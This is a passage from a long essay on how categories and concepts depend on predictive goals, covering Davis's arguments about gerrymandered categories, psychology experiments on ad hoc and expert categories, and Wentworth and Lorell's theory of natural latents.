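Davis (2019) answered Alexander, without naming him, in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*. The following year, in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, Davis described the essay as a "stealth reply". Davis argues that a claim such as "trans women are women" needs an argument from evidence, and that nobody can make it true by definition alone.

Davis and Alexander disagree less about sea animals than their dispute suggests. Davis says that dolphins belong with other water-dwelling animals on one set of features and with mammals on another, and illustrates this with lists of four numbers. The list (1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2) is very close to (1, 2, 2, 1) on the first two numbers and to (8, 9, 9, 10) on the last two. On all four, it is close to neither, at distances of about 11.6 and 9.8 respectively. We have to specify which numbers matter before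 we can say which list it resembles.

Davis's later essay *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021) suggests that the old category was perhaps good enough for sailors, but that people who have learned more about animals can see where it fails. An imaginary critic in the essay asks why ancestry, which interests specialists, should count for more than similarities everyone can see. If categories are for prediction, ancestry should count to the extent that it helps predict what people want to know, so it should count for more with a vet treating a sick dolphin than with Solomon.

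Once people have chosen what to predict and how much each error matters, the data determine which boundary predicts best. Davis demonstrates this in the imaginary factory by giving the blegg category a gerrymandered boundary. The code for the example, *calculations for "Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception"* (2021), lists the combinations of shape and colour that the new category covers. The category includes every true blegg, plus a winding arm that covers three-sixteenths of the rubes.

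| Squared error in predicting | No label | Compact category | Gerrymandered category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueness, shape and vanadium | 13.63 | 1.38 | 4.12 |
| Shape and vanadium only | 6.94 | 0.69 | 1.81 |

An engineer who doesn't care about blueness can leave it out, which changes all the figures. The gerrymandered category still does worse because its extra members are rubes, with low egg-shape scores and no vanadium.

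The argument works only if the loss penalises wide misses more than near ones, as with guessing the size of a number from 1 to 8. Under squared error, the best prediction for a group is its average, and most members of a compact group are close to that average. The average of the gerrymandered group lies between the true bleggs and the added rubes, so it describes neither well.

Davis has since called squared error an ad hoc choice, in an exchange with John Wentworth about where features come from. One reader pointed out that it gives a speaker no reason to report uncertainty. A buyer who needs pure gold for delicate electronics wants to know how much the purity might vary, and a single best estimate doesn't show that. But a different loss would only change how we measure the errors. Given the losses in the forest example, the danger label comes out best by the same kind of calculation, although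 it looks gerrymandered in terms of the ordinary features. Davis likewise allows that "poison" is a useful category for people who care about human health.

Davis rejects the comparison with borders because people don't use borders to make predictions, such as working out a place's longitude from its country and latitude. But if the sorting program sends the message "blegg" for a rube, the machine that extracts vanadium wears down its drill bits on the rube.

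### Preferring a label for its own sake

Davis argues that it explains nothing to say somebody simply values the odd boundary and accepts worse predictions, because we can describe any behaviour as satisfying a preference for that behaviour. We learn what a system is trying to achieve by changing its circumstances and seeing what it does. Suppose an AI pays a dollar to turn a switch on before midnight and then, if a coin lands heads, pays another dollar to turn it off again. After heads, it is two dollars poorer and the switch is where it started, so it isn't consistently pursuing money. It may have a bias towards guaranteed winnings, or it may just like switches to be off after midnight. If it also turns off switches when there is no bet, the second explanation is more likely.

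The gerrymandered category in the factory has an obvious explanation of this kind. The engineer has a stake in the supplier, which earns more for each object labelled a blegg than for each one labelled a rube. The compact categories bring the supplier $1.44 per object on average, and the gerrymandered ones bring about $1.56. Davis scores both systems by squared error minus the supplier's revenue in cents, so lower is better. The compact system scores −142.62 and the gerrymandered one −151.57. The gerrymandered system scores better because it brings in about 11.7 cents more per object, which outweighs its extra 2.74 of squared error. It would score worse if each cent counted for less than about 0.23 units of squared error.

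One could give revenue any weight. With no weight on revenue, the compact categories are a good solution, and with no weight on accuracy, the best policy is to call everything a blegg, which gives the factory no information. Davis regards this policy as pure deception and the ones in between as partly deceptive. The engineer may still prefer one of them, but Davis claims that the engineer should recognise it as a way of misleading the factory.

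People can mislead themselves in the same way. Someone who wants to be funny could redefine "funny" to include their own jokes. Davis argues that if this cheers them up, it is only because they still associate the word with its old meaning. Redefining the word also makes them less likely to practise, because they have spoiled the concept they would have used to notice that they needed to.

In another of Davis's examples, a factory promotes a worker who sorts objects to "Vice President of Sorting" without changing the worker's pay, authority or tasks. People who hear the title expect the worker to manage others and make decisions for the firm, so the title makes their predictions worse. We could avoid these false expectations by treating the title as just another feature of the job, like the colour of a blegg, but then "vice president" would group jobs by what is printed on a business card,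 and we can't predict anything else about this job from the card. The title is attractive only because other vice presidents have authority and high pay.

Grouping things by appearance can be useful even when they are very different inside. Davis imagines two people feeding ducks in a park where an inventor is testing lifelike robot ducks. The robots have plastic insides and store the bread instead of digesting it. Calling them all ducks is fine for people who only want to watch them, because the robots look and behave like real ducks, but it would be a bad category for someone studying what ducks eat.

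### If everyone knows where the boundary is

Some readers of Davis's essay objected that an odd boundary deceives nobody if its user declares it. A listener who knows that someone's "bleggs" include a few rubes can allow for that and still draw correct conclusions.

In an example from Davis's essay, a seller delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. In one version, the seller is lying, but the buyer lives in a place where a third of all bars sold as gold are silver, and expects this. In the other, the seller has said openly that "gold" includes silver bars with odd serial numbers. The receipt, the metal and the buyer's expectations are the same in both versions. Davis concludes that lying at a known rate is functionally no different from using a less accurate category that misclassifies things at the same rate.

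When a reader pressed the objection, Davis answered that whether a statement is a lie depends on what people take the word to mean. But if the buyer's knowledge makes the odd category honest, it should also excuse a liar whose rate of lying the buyer knows. The objectors can fairly reply that an open rule can tell people more than a known error rate does. Another reader imagined someone who uses "book" for both books and vegan chocolate bars. Listeners would be less sure what to expect but would still have a decent idea. If "book" covered books and a few random other things, listeners could not prepare for the other things, which the speaker could change at any time. The buyer could also use the serial numbers to separate the metal bars, which would be impossible if the seller had lied at random.

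I think the objectors are right about deception, but declaring the boundary does much less for accuracy. The average squared error of 4.12 that Davis gives for the gerrymandered category is for a receiver who already knows exactly where the boundary is. A receiver who took the labels in their old sense would have an error of about 4.74. Declaring the boundary therefore reduces the error by only 0.62, leaving the error at almost three times the 1.38 of the compact categories.

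One reader suggested that odd categories can also have a more benign purpose, using the example of a "neural fireplace" that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fire. If most people are as happy with it as with a wood or electric fire, they could reasonably ask an architect for "a fireplace" and accept any of the three. Davis agreed, if people want the experience of a fire, but said it would be a bad reason to include the device just because the head of the company that makes it is a friend who would otherwise be sad. The reader replied that the company head's friends might sincerely want to please him, in which case his wishes would be another feature for the category to track. The reader suggested that calling trans women women might likewise be a true signal of how people in a community treat one another, and that its accuracy depends on what those people actually value.

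Davis answered that a category based only on what somebody wants in it is "thin", because membership predicts nothing further. This is a good answer when the label has no other consequences, but a weaker one when a community treats everyone under the label alike, because the label then predicts that treatment. Such a label can accurately predict how people behave while predicting little about bodies or fireplaces, so listeners need to know which it is meant to predict.

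### When the emergency ends

Davis accepts that using a generous definition of "meat" might be right, even if it is less accurate, if it led people to eat substitutes and spared animals a great deal of suffering. In this case, Davis says, "the stakes are genuinely high". But high stakes don't make the definition's predictions any better. A diner who orders a burger and cares about its texture will still be disappointed by a poor substitute.

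A danger label improves the predictions that matter most, so it needs no such exception. It is justified when there isn't room or time for the ordinary kinds as well, and the expected harm from misjudging danger is greater than the harm from guessing the ordinary features. If a label helps only through its effect on people, its supporters have to show that the benefit is real, that it outweighs the errors of everyone who relies on the label, and that a separate word or a change in how people behave wouldn't achieve the same thing.

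Either kind of category can stay in use after the need for it has passed. Suppose the forest becomes safer, and only one animal in 1,000 is dangerous. A traveller who records each animal's kind and ignores the danger now has an average loss of 1, while one who still records only danger has an average loss of 5. If the old notes record each animal only as "dangerous" or "safe", the traveller also can't recover the animals' kinds from them and would have to find the same animals again.

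Labels that worked by misleading people cause a different problem later. Davis mentions that officials could tell the public that masks don't prevent respiratory disease, to save supplies for medical staff. Once there were enough masks for everyone, officials would want to tell people to wear them, and those who had believed the first message might not believe the second.

Keeping the emergency category separate from the ordinary ones avoids much of this. A word can have more than one sense, and *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021) gives the example of "water", which only sometimes includes ice. The traveller who used three values, "dangerous" and the two safe kinds, incurs a penalty of only 0.005 per animal in the safer forest. If the last dangerous animal leaves, the traveller stops using the word "dangerous", and the notebook becomes an ordinary record of kinds.

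## What experiments show about people's categories

The traveller in the forest could calculate which label would be simplest. People who sort trees or medicines rarely do this, so only experiments can show whether their categories depend on their tasks.

### Categories made for the occasion

In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) describes categories that people invent to reach a goal, such as things to take from a burning house. The members of that category can be as different as a dog and a stereo. The categories he tested included "things that can float", "ways to make friends" and "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia".

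Some examples of a common category are more typical than others, as a chair is more typical furniture than a bookcase. Barsalou found the same for ad hoc categories. For each of 18 categories, twelve students rated how typical six examples were. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.56 for the ad hoc categories and 0.50 for common ones such as fruit and vehicles. The difference was not reliable.

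A typical bird resembles many other birds. But for categories such as "things not to eat on a diet", Barsalou had found in earlier experiments that resemblance to other members did not affect how typical a member was. The best examples were the foods with the most calories. A dieter using this category has one variable to predict, so only similarity on that variable matters.

Ad hoc categories are also harder to remember. Barsalou showed 36 students 48 words in 12 groups of four. Some students saw groups from common categories, others saw groups from ad hoc categories, and the rest saw unrelated words. The table shows what they recalled without help.

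| Groups of words | Words recalled | Groups with at least one word recalled (of 12) | Words recalled from each of those groups (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common categories | 58% | 9.42 | 2.94 |
| Ad hoc categories | 42% | 7.33 | 2.72 |
| Unrelated words | 33% | 7.33 | 2.15 |

Students given ad hoc categories remembered no more groups than students given unrelated words, but they recalled more words from the groups they did remember.

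People also need the goal in mind to see the category. In another experiment, 24 students tried to say what sets of four items had in common. One set was "get involved in local politics", "get rich", "have a garage sale" and "go to school". Half the students first read a short story for each set. The story for this one was about a man who had moved to California and made no good friends there. Students recognised fruit without a story, but for each ad hoc set, the twelve without stories came up with nearly six different categories between them, compared with about two for the twelve with stories.

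Barsalou thinks this arrangement is useful because thinking of emergency firewood every time we saw a chair would be distracting. He suggests that people often find the members of an ad hoc category by searching a familiar one. Someone trying to think of restaurants with a view of the sunset might go through the local restaurants and consider which have large windows facing west. The information desk did much the same when it stored colour and time and worked out grue on request. The experiments were small and Barsalou picked the categories by intuition, so he claims only that some ad hoc categories work this way.

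### Trees and the people who work with them

A goal that lasts for years might change people's familiar categories. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, describe an earlier study in which 24 tree experts from the Chicago area sorted the names of 48 species into groups that "go together by nature". Taxonomists, who worked mainly in research and education, made no groups based on practical goals. Landscapers made the most of these groups, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. Park maintenance workers often set apart "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep. Even so, most of the experts' groups followed biological classification or the tree's form, though the words "by nature" may have encouraged this.

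Lynch and colleagues also asked the experts, and 20 students, how good an example of a tree each species was. Height and weediness predicted the experts' ratings better than similarity to other trees did, although the usual account of common categories says the most similar species should be the best examples. The experts rated white oak highest and grey dogwood, one of the shortest species, lowest. Eastern cottonwood, the tallest of the 48 species but also one of the weediest, came 29th. The students' ratings mostly followed how familiar they were with each species. Practical experience had therefore affected even the ordinary category "tree".

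The groups of experts also made different predictions. In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) told tree experts about two new diseases and asked which was likely to affect more other kinds of tree. In one question, one disease affected white pine and weeping willow, and the other affected two species of birch. Taxonomists chose the disease of the more varied pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%, but maintenance workers only 27%. In the birch question, almost all the maintenance workers chose the birch disease, often because birches fall ill easily and are widely planted, so the disease has more chances to spread. They were predicting how a disease moves through a city, while many of the taxonomists were treating each pair as a sample of all trees.

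These studies compare people who already had different jobs. The taxonomists and landscapers generally had more formal education than the maintenance workers, so the work itself may explain only part of the difference.

People also rely on categories they didn't form for any task of their own. Coley and colleagues asked American students and Itzaj Maya people in Guatemala, who know much more about local wildlife, to generalise about plants and animals. Both groups generalised to a whole category such as "oak" or "trout" about as readily as to a narrower kind, and much less readily to all trees or all fish. The students knew little about trout, and Coley and colleagues suspect that the students were relying on how their language names living things.

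### When people leave detail out of a cause

To separate the effect of a goal from the effect of training, an experimenter has to give similar people different goals. Kinney and Lombrozo did this as part of six online experiments with 2,364 people in the United States, reported in *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024). According to their theory, people prefer the least detailed account of a cause unless the missing detail would help them make a decision. "Smoking causes cancer", for example, leaves out how many cigarettes a person smokes.

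One of their examples involves someone stocking a pharmacy with headache medicines. Type-1 Reptol helps 98% of patients, Type-2 Reptol helps 70%, and both types of Psylo help 1%. If the four are equally common, a label that gives only "Reptol" or "Psylo" loses about 0.06 bits of information about whether a patient will improve. To find out whether those bits matter, Kinney and Lombrozo use the standard formula for the value of information:

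VOI(O) = Σ p(o) maxₐ E(u | a, o) − maxₐ E(u | a)

Here O is what the person can observe, a is an action, u is the payoff and E is its average. The sum gives the average payoff for someone who sees O and then takes the best action. The formula subtracts from this sum the average payoff of the best action chosen without seeing O. The value lost by using a coarser label is the VOI of the detailed label minus the VOI of the coarse one.

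Suppose the manager wants every medicine that helps at least a certain share of patients, and the payoff is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

| What the person knows about each medicine | Average payoff, threshold 50% | Average payoff, threshold 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Reptol or Psylo | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ingredient and type | 1 | 1 |
| Value lost by leaving out the type | 0 | 0.25 |

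With a threshold of 50%, both types of Reptol should be stocked, so knowing the type doesn't help. With a threshold of 80%, only Type-1 Reptol should be stocked. Knowing just the ingredient is then no better than knowing nothing, because someone who stocks no medicines is already right three times in four. Ignoring the type loses the same number of bits at both thresholds. The value lost equals the number of bits lost when the person's only aim is to forecast the outcome and the forecast is scored with log loss.

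Kinney and Lombrozo's first experiments involved no decision. They told 450 people about the Bricofly, an imaginary insect, or about a similar mushroom or rock. Bricofly larvae developed blue wings 1% of the time in cold tanks and 70% of the time in warm, dry ones. In warm, humid tanks the figure was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the participant. People then rated how good it would be to include certain claims in a summary, such as the coarse claim that a warm tank causes blue wings, or the more detailed claim that a warm, humid tank does. In a second experiment, the figure for warm, dry tanks was 55%, and 483 people rated the coarse claim before they saw the detailed ones.

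| Experiment | Bits lost by leaving out humidity | People who rated the coarse claim above the best detailed one |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 36% |
| First | 0.01 | 21% |
| First | 0.06 | 10% |
| Second | 0 | 39% |
| Second | 0.04 | 10% |
| Second | 0.11 | 2% |

On average, people rated the coarse claim higher when humidity made no difference and the detailed claim higher when humidity made a large difference. The preference for brevity was modest, since fewer than two people in five strictly preferred the coarse claim even when humidity was irrelevant.

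People might instead have been choosing the cause that most raised the probability of the effect. A third experiment, with 458 people, tested this by varying the size of that increase while keeping the information loss at zero. The preference for the coarse claim hardly changed, as the theory predicts.

The fourth experiment used the pharmacy story and a similar one about training new employees, and gave some of its 372 participants a threshold of 50% and others 80%. Those given 80% clearly preferred the claim about Type-1 Reptol to the one about Reptol in general, while those given 50% rated the two about equally. This only partly supports the theory, because if people generally preferred compression, they should have rated the coarse claim higher when the detail was useless. Kinney and Lombrozo suggest that people may keep some detail the present decision doesn't require because they also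 want to predict accurately in general, or because they aren't sure what they will need to know later.

About half the participants in this experiment failed its comprehension checks, and Kinney and Lombrozo excluded them from the main analysis. Including them gave a similar overall pattern.

People might follow conversational norms when they write a summary for somebody else, so the fifth experiment asked 400 people to write down what they themselves had learned, without the data in front of them. More people distinguished the types when the type affected the decision, and more wrote things like "Reptol of either type is effective" when it didn't. Kinney and Lombrozo take this as evidence that people had stored a coarser account in memory. However, someone who writes "of either type" still remembers that there are two. Statements that left the types out were not reliably more common when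 the type didn't affect the decision, so the experiment is better evidence about what people report than about what they forget.

In the last experiment, 202 people played a game in which they could buy a card to remind them how strong various remedies were. The coarse card showed only that mushrooms were stronger than flowers, while the detailed card ranked all five remedies. When the cards cost the same, a large majority bought the detailed one. When the detailed card cost 20 gold coins more, many switched to the coarse one, especially if the mushrooms were all about equally strong. In another version, with 182 people, price again affected people's choices, but how much the coarse card left out had no reliable effect. The evidence that people choose less detail when detail costs more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they weigh exactly how much the detail is worth.

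All these tasks were simple enough to understand in a few minutes, and scientists building a model over several years may behave differently. Kinney and Lombrozo also cite a study in which people explaining a single event preferred concrete details even when those details didn't help predict it.

### Faces and the cost of recording them

A task may also affect which features people represent. People usually find a blend of several faces more attractive than the originals. The effect shrinks or reverses if they first have to sort the faces by race or gender and the blend combines faces from different groups. It also reverses for faces they recognise. People in the Netherlands and New Zealand rated blends of celebrities who were famous in only one of the two countries. They liked the blends more than the original faces when the celebrities were famous only in the other country, and less when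 the celebrities were famous in their own.

*Beauty-in-averageness and its contextual modulations* (Ryali and Yu, 2018) proposes that people prefer faces that take less effort to encode, and that common combinations of features take the least. In this account, when people aren't sorting faces into groups, a face's attractiveness rises with log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of its features x among faces in general. When people are sorting them, they concentrate on the features that separate the groups. Attractiveness then rises with log p(x | c), where x is now only those features and c is the group to which the viewer assigns the face.

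In their simulations, two racial groups differ on one feature, with averages of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. A face that blends the two groups evenly scores 0. When the viewer isn't sorting faces by race, the model treats all faces as one bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the blend takes about 0.7 fewer bits to record than a face at either group's average. When the viewer is sorting by race, the same blend lies two standard deviations from the average of whichever group it is assigned to, and takes about 2.9 more bits to record than a face at that average.

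The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings in an experiment on sorting by gender. A rival explanation is that people find mixed faces difficult to sort and mistake their annoyance for dislike of the face. Ryali and Yu describe an experiment that could separate the two explanations. Until someone settles the question, the ratings are only indirect evidence about how people represent faces, because they measure how much people like a face, not the resources needed to encode it.

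### Why some categories are hard to learn

People learn some categories more easily than others. In a 1961 experiment, the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three features, such as shape, colour and size, each with two possible values. The easiest rule to learn used one feature, such as "black". A rule that used two, such as "black triangles and white squares", was harder. The hardest was one in which changing any single feature moved an object to the other group.

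In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman reported that the difficulty of learning a category rises with its Boolean complexity, which is the number of times features appear in the shortest rule that uses only "and", "or" and "not". The three rules above have complexities of 1, 4 and 10. Each divides the objects into two equal groups, so the entropy of the predicted variable is 1 bit in every case and can't explain why some of the rules are harder to learn.

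Boolean complexity can explain how hard a category is to learn, but only given a list of features. If someone records each coin separately, "the coins differ" has a complexity of 4, because the rule mentions each coin twice. If they instead record one coin and whether the two match, "the coins differ" has a complexity of 1, and "the other coin is heads" has a complexity of 4. Feldman's finding is about how people combine the features they already notice, and doesn't explain why they notice those features rather than others.

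Practice may help people use ad hoc categories as easily as common ones. Barsalou describes unfinished work with Ross in which people saw members of ad hoc categories and were then unexpectedly asked to estimate how many they had seen from each. At first they couldn't, although people do this well for common categories. After using the ad hoc categories repeatedly for a week, they did equally well with both. Similarly, a maintenance worker who has dealt with weed trees for years may recognise one immediately, without combining fast growth, weak wood and high upkeep each time.

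## How far different observers arrive at the same concepts

Taxonomists and park workers in Chicago made different predictions about tree diseases, but most of the groups they sorted trees into followed biological classification. People who have never met and want different things also agree fairly well about which plants are trees and which water is hot. This agreement needs an explanation if the simplest representation depends on what someone has to predict.

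*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that human groups on different continents, with different languages and customs, form concepts for the same stable regularities. But it argues against concluding that concepts exist with fixed boundaries, because the boundaries of high-level concepts have moved repeatedly in the history of inquiry.

A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that the agreement on concepts comes before language. Wentworth and Lorell infer that the baby does nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before hearing the word. Five examples labelled "yes" or "no" can pick out one meaning from at most 32, but even eight objects can be divided into "yes" and "no" in 256 ways. So the baby must already have a short list of candidates that includes the parent's meaning.

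### Natural latents

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observed things, X₁ and X₂, which are related. Each of them posits a latent variable to explain the relation, and they may posit different ones. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).
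- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

In the earlier example of three words, the topic is a natural latent because any one word reveals it and, once you know the topic, one word doesn't help you predict the others.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, and Bob's satisfies at least the mediation condition, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. Alice's variable can be calculated from either one, so it is independent of itself. This is possible only if it has a single value for each value of Bob's variable.

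The guarantee holds whatever latent variable Bob posits. He might track the topic together with the writer's mood, or just memorise the first word, and he could still work out the topic. Alice's latent variable must be recoverable from X₁ and X₂ separately for the guarantee to hold, because Bob could use X₁ alone as his latent variable, as in the second example, or X₂ alone. If Alice's and Bob's latent variables are both natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

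Translation can still take some work. Suppose Alice and Bob observe the wavelength a stone reflects and whether it matches a piece of dyed cloth, and each observation corresponds exactly to the stone's colour. Colour is then a natural latent. If Bob thinks in terms of grue, grue alone can't explain why the two observations are related, because they are still correlated among grue stones. He also has to keep track of the time, and he can work out a stone's colour from the time and whether it is grue. So the theorem guarantees that Bob has the information about colour, but he may have no word for it.

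The guarantee also requires Bob to explain the relation between the two observations completely. Someone who never needs to predict one from the other has no reason to explain that relation, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Exact natural latents are rare. One exists only if some quantity can be calculated with certainty from either observation, and the observations are independent once that quantity is known. The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. If Λ is Bob's latent variable and Λ′ is Alice's,

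H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The left side is how much of Alice's variable remains unknown to Bob. The first term on the right is the part of the relation between the observations that Bob's variable does not explain. Each of the other two terms is the uncertainty left about Alice's variable after seeing only one of the observations.

In the version of the word example where "crane" replaces "cat" and "hammer", a single word leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the topic on average. If Alice and Bob each see two words, the inequality's upper bound on their disagreement is 1 bit, which is useless because the topic is only 1 bit. But if X₁ and X₂ are pages of ten words each, a page fails to reveal the topic only when all ten words are "crane", which happens once in 1,024 pages. The bound then falls to about 0.002 bits.

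Wentworth and Lorell calculate a similar example with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the first. By their general formula, someone who knows the bias then has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about Carol's result. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate, as in the inequality above, lowers this limit to 0.058 bits. Because these figures are averages, the uncertainty can be much higher for particular coins, reaching nearly a full bit when the coin is almost fair.

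Both examples group many small observations into two large batches. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this because their error bound gets worse as the number of observations grows. In an earlier version of the paper, they used a looser redundancy condition. It required only that any one observation could be dropped without losing information about the latent variable. A thousand rolls of a biased die nearly meet this condition, since any 999 of them give almost the same estimate of the bias.

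How observers divide up their data can decide whether a natural latent exists. In a version of the earlier example, Alice and Bob see the same two words, drawn from the original words without "crane". Alice treats each word as one observation, so the topic is a natural latent. Bob's first observation is what kind of thing the words name, and his second is whether each word comes earlier or later in the alphabet than the other word for that kind of thing. Bob's two observations are independent, and the second gives no information about the topic, so he has no relation to explain and no reason to posit a topic. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that the observers agree on some way of dividing what they see, as well as on the probabilities.

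### Temperature and trees

Temperature meets the conditions well. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk has nearly the same temperature as any other. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in one chunk are almost no help in predicting those in a distant one. People who measure different parts of the same gas, and use one part to predict another, will therefore all arrive at something equivalent to temperature.

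Trees are harder, because a single tree may not be typical. It might have lost its leaves or been struck by lightning. The observations therefore have to be large random samples of trees. Two such samples give similar estimates of how tall trees grow or what their wood is like, and someone who knows these general facts can learn little more about one sample from the other. The natural latent is the body of general facts about trees, most of which no single person knows.

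People can still form different concepts if they have seen different trees. Someone who has only seen firs will include needles and cones among the general facts about trees. If the trees include both firs and acacias, no single latent variable is natural over individual trees, because explaining why two firs are alike requires facts about firs that can't be learned from an acacia. The general concept of a tree reappears when each species, rather than each tree, counts as one observation. The shared facts are then those that can be learned from any species.

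### Gas pressure and the position of one particle

In a 2024 conversation with John Wentworth, Martín Soto suggested that someone who cared about the exact position of one particle in a gas would have no use for the concept of pressure.

Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural for this person. Pressure, volume and temperature summarise almost everything that a measurement now can reveal about the state of the gas much later. The particle's later position is part of that state, so these variables also summarise what can be known about it.

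Soto wasn't convinced, and asked why an observer shouldn't group the possible states of the gas by the particle's position instead of by pressure. States with the same pressure can have the particle anywhere, so learning the pressure gives no information about where the particle is.

Wentworth's answer was that observers can track only what their instruments distinguish, and then choose which parts of that to discard. The particle's future depends on tiny details of the present, because collisions magnify small differences. If each collision makes an error ten times larger, measuring ten more decimal places extends the forecast by only ten collisions. A molecule in ordinary air has billions of collisions every second, so the detail from any realistic instrument soon becomes useless for prediction.

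The two positions are compatible. Pressure, volume and temperature are a sufficient representation for predicting where the particle will be much later, but they aren't the smallest one. By then the particle could be almost anywhere in the container, so only the container's shape helps, and the pressure can be left out. Wentworth gave an even more extreme case, in which someone wants to know only the tenth digit of the particle's position. Nothing they can measure improves on a blind guess, so a blank record is as good as any. An unusual interest in one particle therefore leads to fewer concepts, and it doesn't produce a rival to pressure. (Over a short enough time, with a precise enough instrument, it could.)

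By the end of this exchange they agreed that natural abstractions, Wentworth's term for such summaries, depend on the observer. An observer with different senses can distinguish different states and may need a different summary. The summary also depends on the observer's goals if it only has to predict one particular variable rather than everything the senses can track. Soto noted that an evolved creature will mostly have goals it can detect its progress towards, since otherwise the machinery for pursuing them would serve no purpose. This limits how far its goals can diverge from what it can sense.

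### Not knowing what one will need

Soto then asked why this dependence on goals didn't worry Wentworth, who hopes to find recognisable concepts inside AI systems, since an AI might develop a goal about obscure patterns of molecules and form concepts suited to that goal.

Wentworth answered with the example of a game whose players learn how to win only late in the game. Until then, it makes sense for them to gather information, collect resources and build general-purpose tools, because these are likely to help whatever the winning condition turns out to be. Goals of this kind reward learning many widely useful abstractions and being able to pick up new ones when needed.

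Uncertainty about future questions leads observers to the same representation only when they have enough room to prepare for all of them. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a number from 0 to 7 and will later be asked either whether it is odd or whether it is at least four. Alice expects the first question nine times in ten, and Bob expects the second nine times in ten. If each has room for 2 bits and wants to be right every time, they keep the same record, because the coarsest sufficient partition depends on which questions might come up and not on how often. If each has room for only 1 bit, Alice should record whether the number is odd, and Bob should record whether it is at least four.

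The second part of Wentworth's reply partly makes up for this. Nobody can track every regularity in the world, but Wentworth claims that people can learn to use practically any natural abstraction once they have a reason to pay attention to it. Soto restated the idea in terms of instruments. People can't see infrared light, but they discovered it and built thermal cameras, and they now handle heat images almost as easily as ordinary ones. Someone whose survival depended on the position of one electron would start to care about that too. As observers learn to track more things, the peculiarities of their original senses and goals should matter less. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it.

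Soto also considered removing this dependence by defining a natural abstraction as a property that is a good summary, on average, for most observers and goals. This definition needs a rule for how much each observer counts, which Soto expected to be tricky. In a population of Alices and Bobs with 1 bit each, the best shared record is whichever one the majority wants, so changing who is counted can reverse the result. An average also won't be much use to any observer if their abstractions are very different, so the definition's usefulness depends on how much observers actually converge.

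### Where features come from

Davis's essay on unnatural categories measures how well a category predicts a chosen set of features. In a discussion with Davis, Wentworth objected that there is no standard list of features, and that finding the right ones is most of the problem.

Davis accepted this. When someone sorts whole numbers, the grouping depends entirely on whether they want to predict the numbers' size or whether they are odd. Davis wondered whether the exact measure of distance, such as squared error, was secondary.

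Wentworth proposes building features out of conditional independence, the property that mediation requires. In a photograph of a red bicycle, small patches of the frame have related pixel values, but this relation largely disappears once the bicycle's colour is known. A program that searches for quantities with this effect can find the colour without anyone listing it as a feature. It can then treat such quantities as new data and search again for what relates them. Davis asked whether any transformation of the pixels that revealed such patterns would probably correspond to something real, and Wentworth thought this was roughly right. Another participant suspected that people are also born with rules about which features to look for.

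This explains how someone could get from pixels to colours and from colours to objects, but conditional independence isn't always enough to choose between features. It doesn't distinguish between the three columns in the table of two coins, and it favours colour over grue only when other variables, such as wavelength, follow colour. The search also has to start from pixels, which depend on the design of the camera or eye.

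### Is the account circular?

One critic of Wentworth's approach argued that explaining "dog" as a cluster of similar things assumes what it is meant to explain. There are endless features to compare, so someone has to know that fur, genomes and barking are worth comparing, and they know this because they already know about dogs.

One of two issues Wentworth separated is that a cluster's members depend on its centre, while its centre depends on its members. This apparent circularity amounts to two different equations with two unknowns, and such equations often have only a few solutions. Suppose we want to divide the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 11 into two groups, so that each number is closer to the average of its own group than to the average of the other. Of the seven ways to divide them, only {1, 2} and {9, 11} works. If we put 1 and 9 together, for example, the averages are 5 and 6.5, so 9 is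 closer to the average of the other group.

The equations also don't determine which features to compare. If numbers are grouped by whether they are odd or even, 2 is in a group by itself. Wentworth answers that clusters such as "dog" stay much the same under many different choices of features. The critic thought this was an important fact about abstractions but didn't think it removed the circularity, because people had already limited themselves to features they considered relevant. The critic preferred the history of thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat can move things and only later arrived at its concepts.

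Some categories are more robust than others to differences in what observers care about. A dog's skull, DNA and bark all place it in the same group, so people who care about different ones will still agree. Whales have the fins of a fish and the lungs of a mammal, so King Solomon groups them with fish and the biologist groups them with mammals.

### When two sets of notebooks must match

Natural latents concern a single shared variable. Eisenstat's theory of condensation leads to a similar result about whole systems of concepts. The theory scores a set of notebooks by how much a clerk has to fetch to answer each set of questions.

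Suppose Alice and Bob run information desks with the same list of questions. For any set of questions B, let Y↑B be all of Alice's notebooks whose tags include everything in B, and let Z↑B be Bob's. If both desks are perfect condensations, then for every B

H(Y↑B | Z↑B) = 0 and H(Z↑B | Y↑B) = 0

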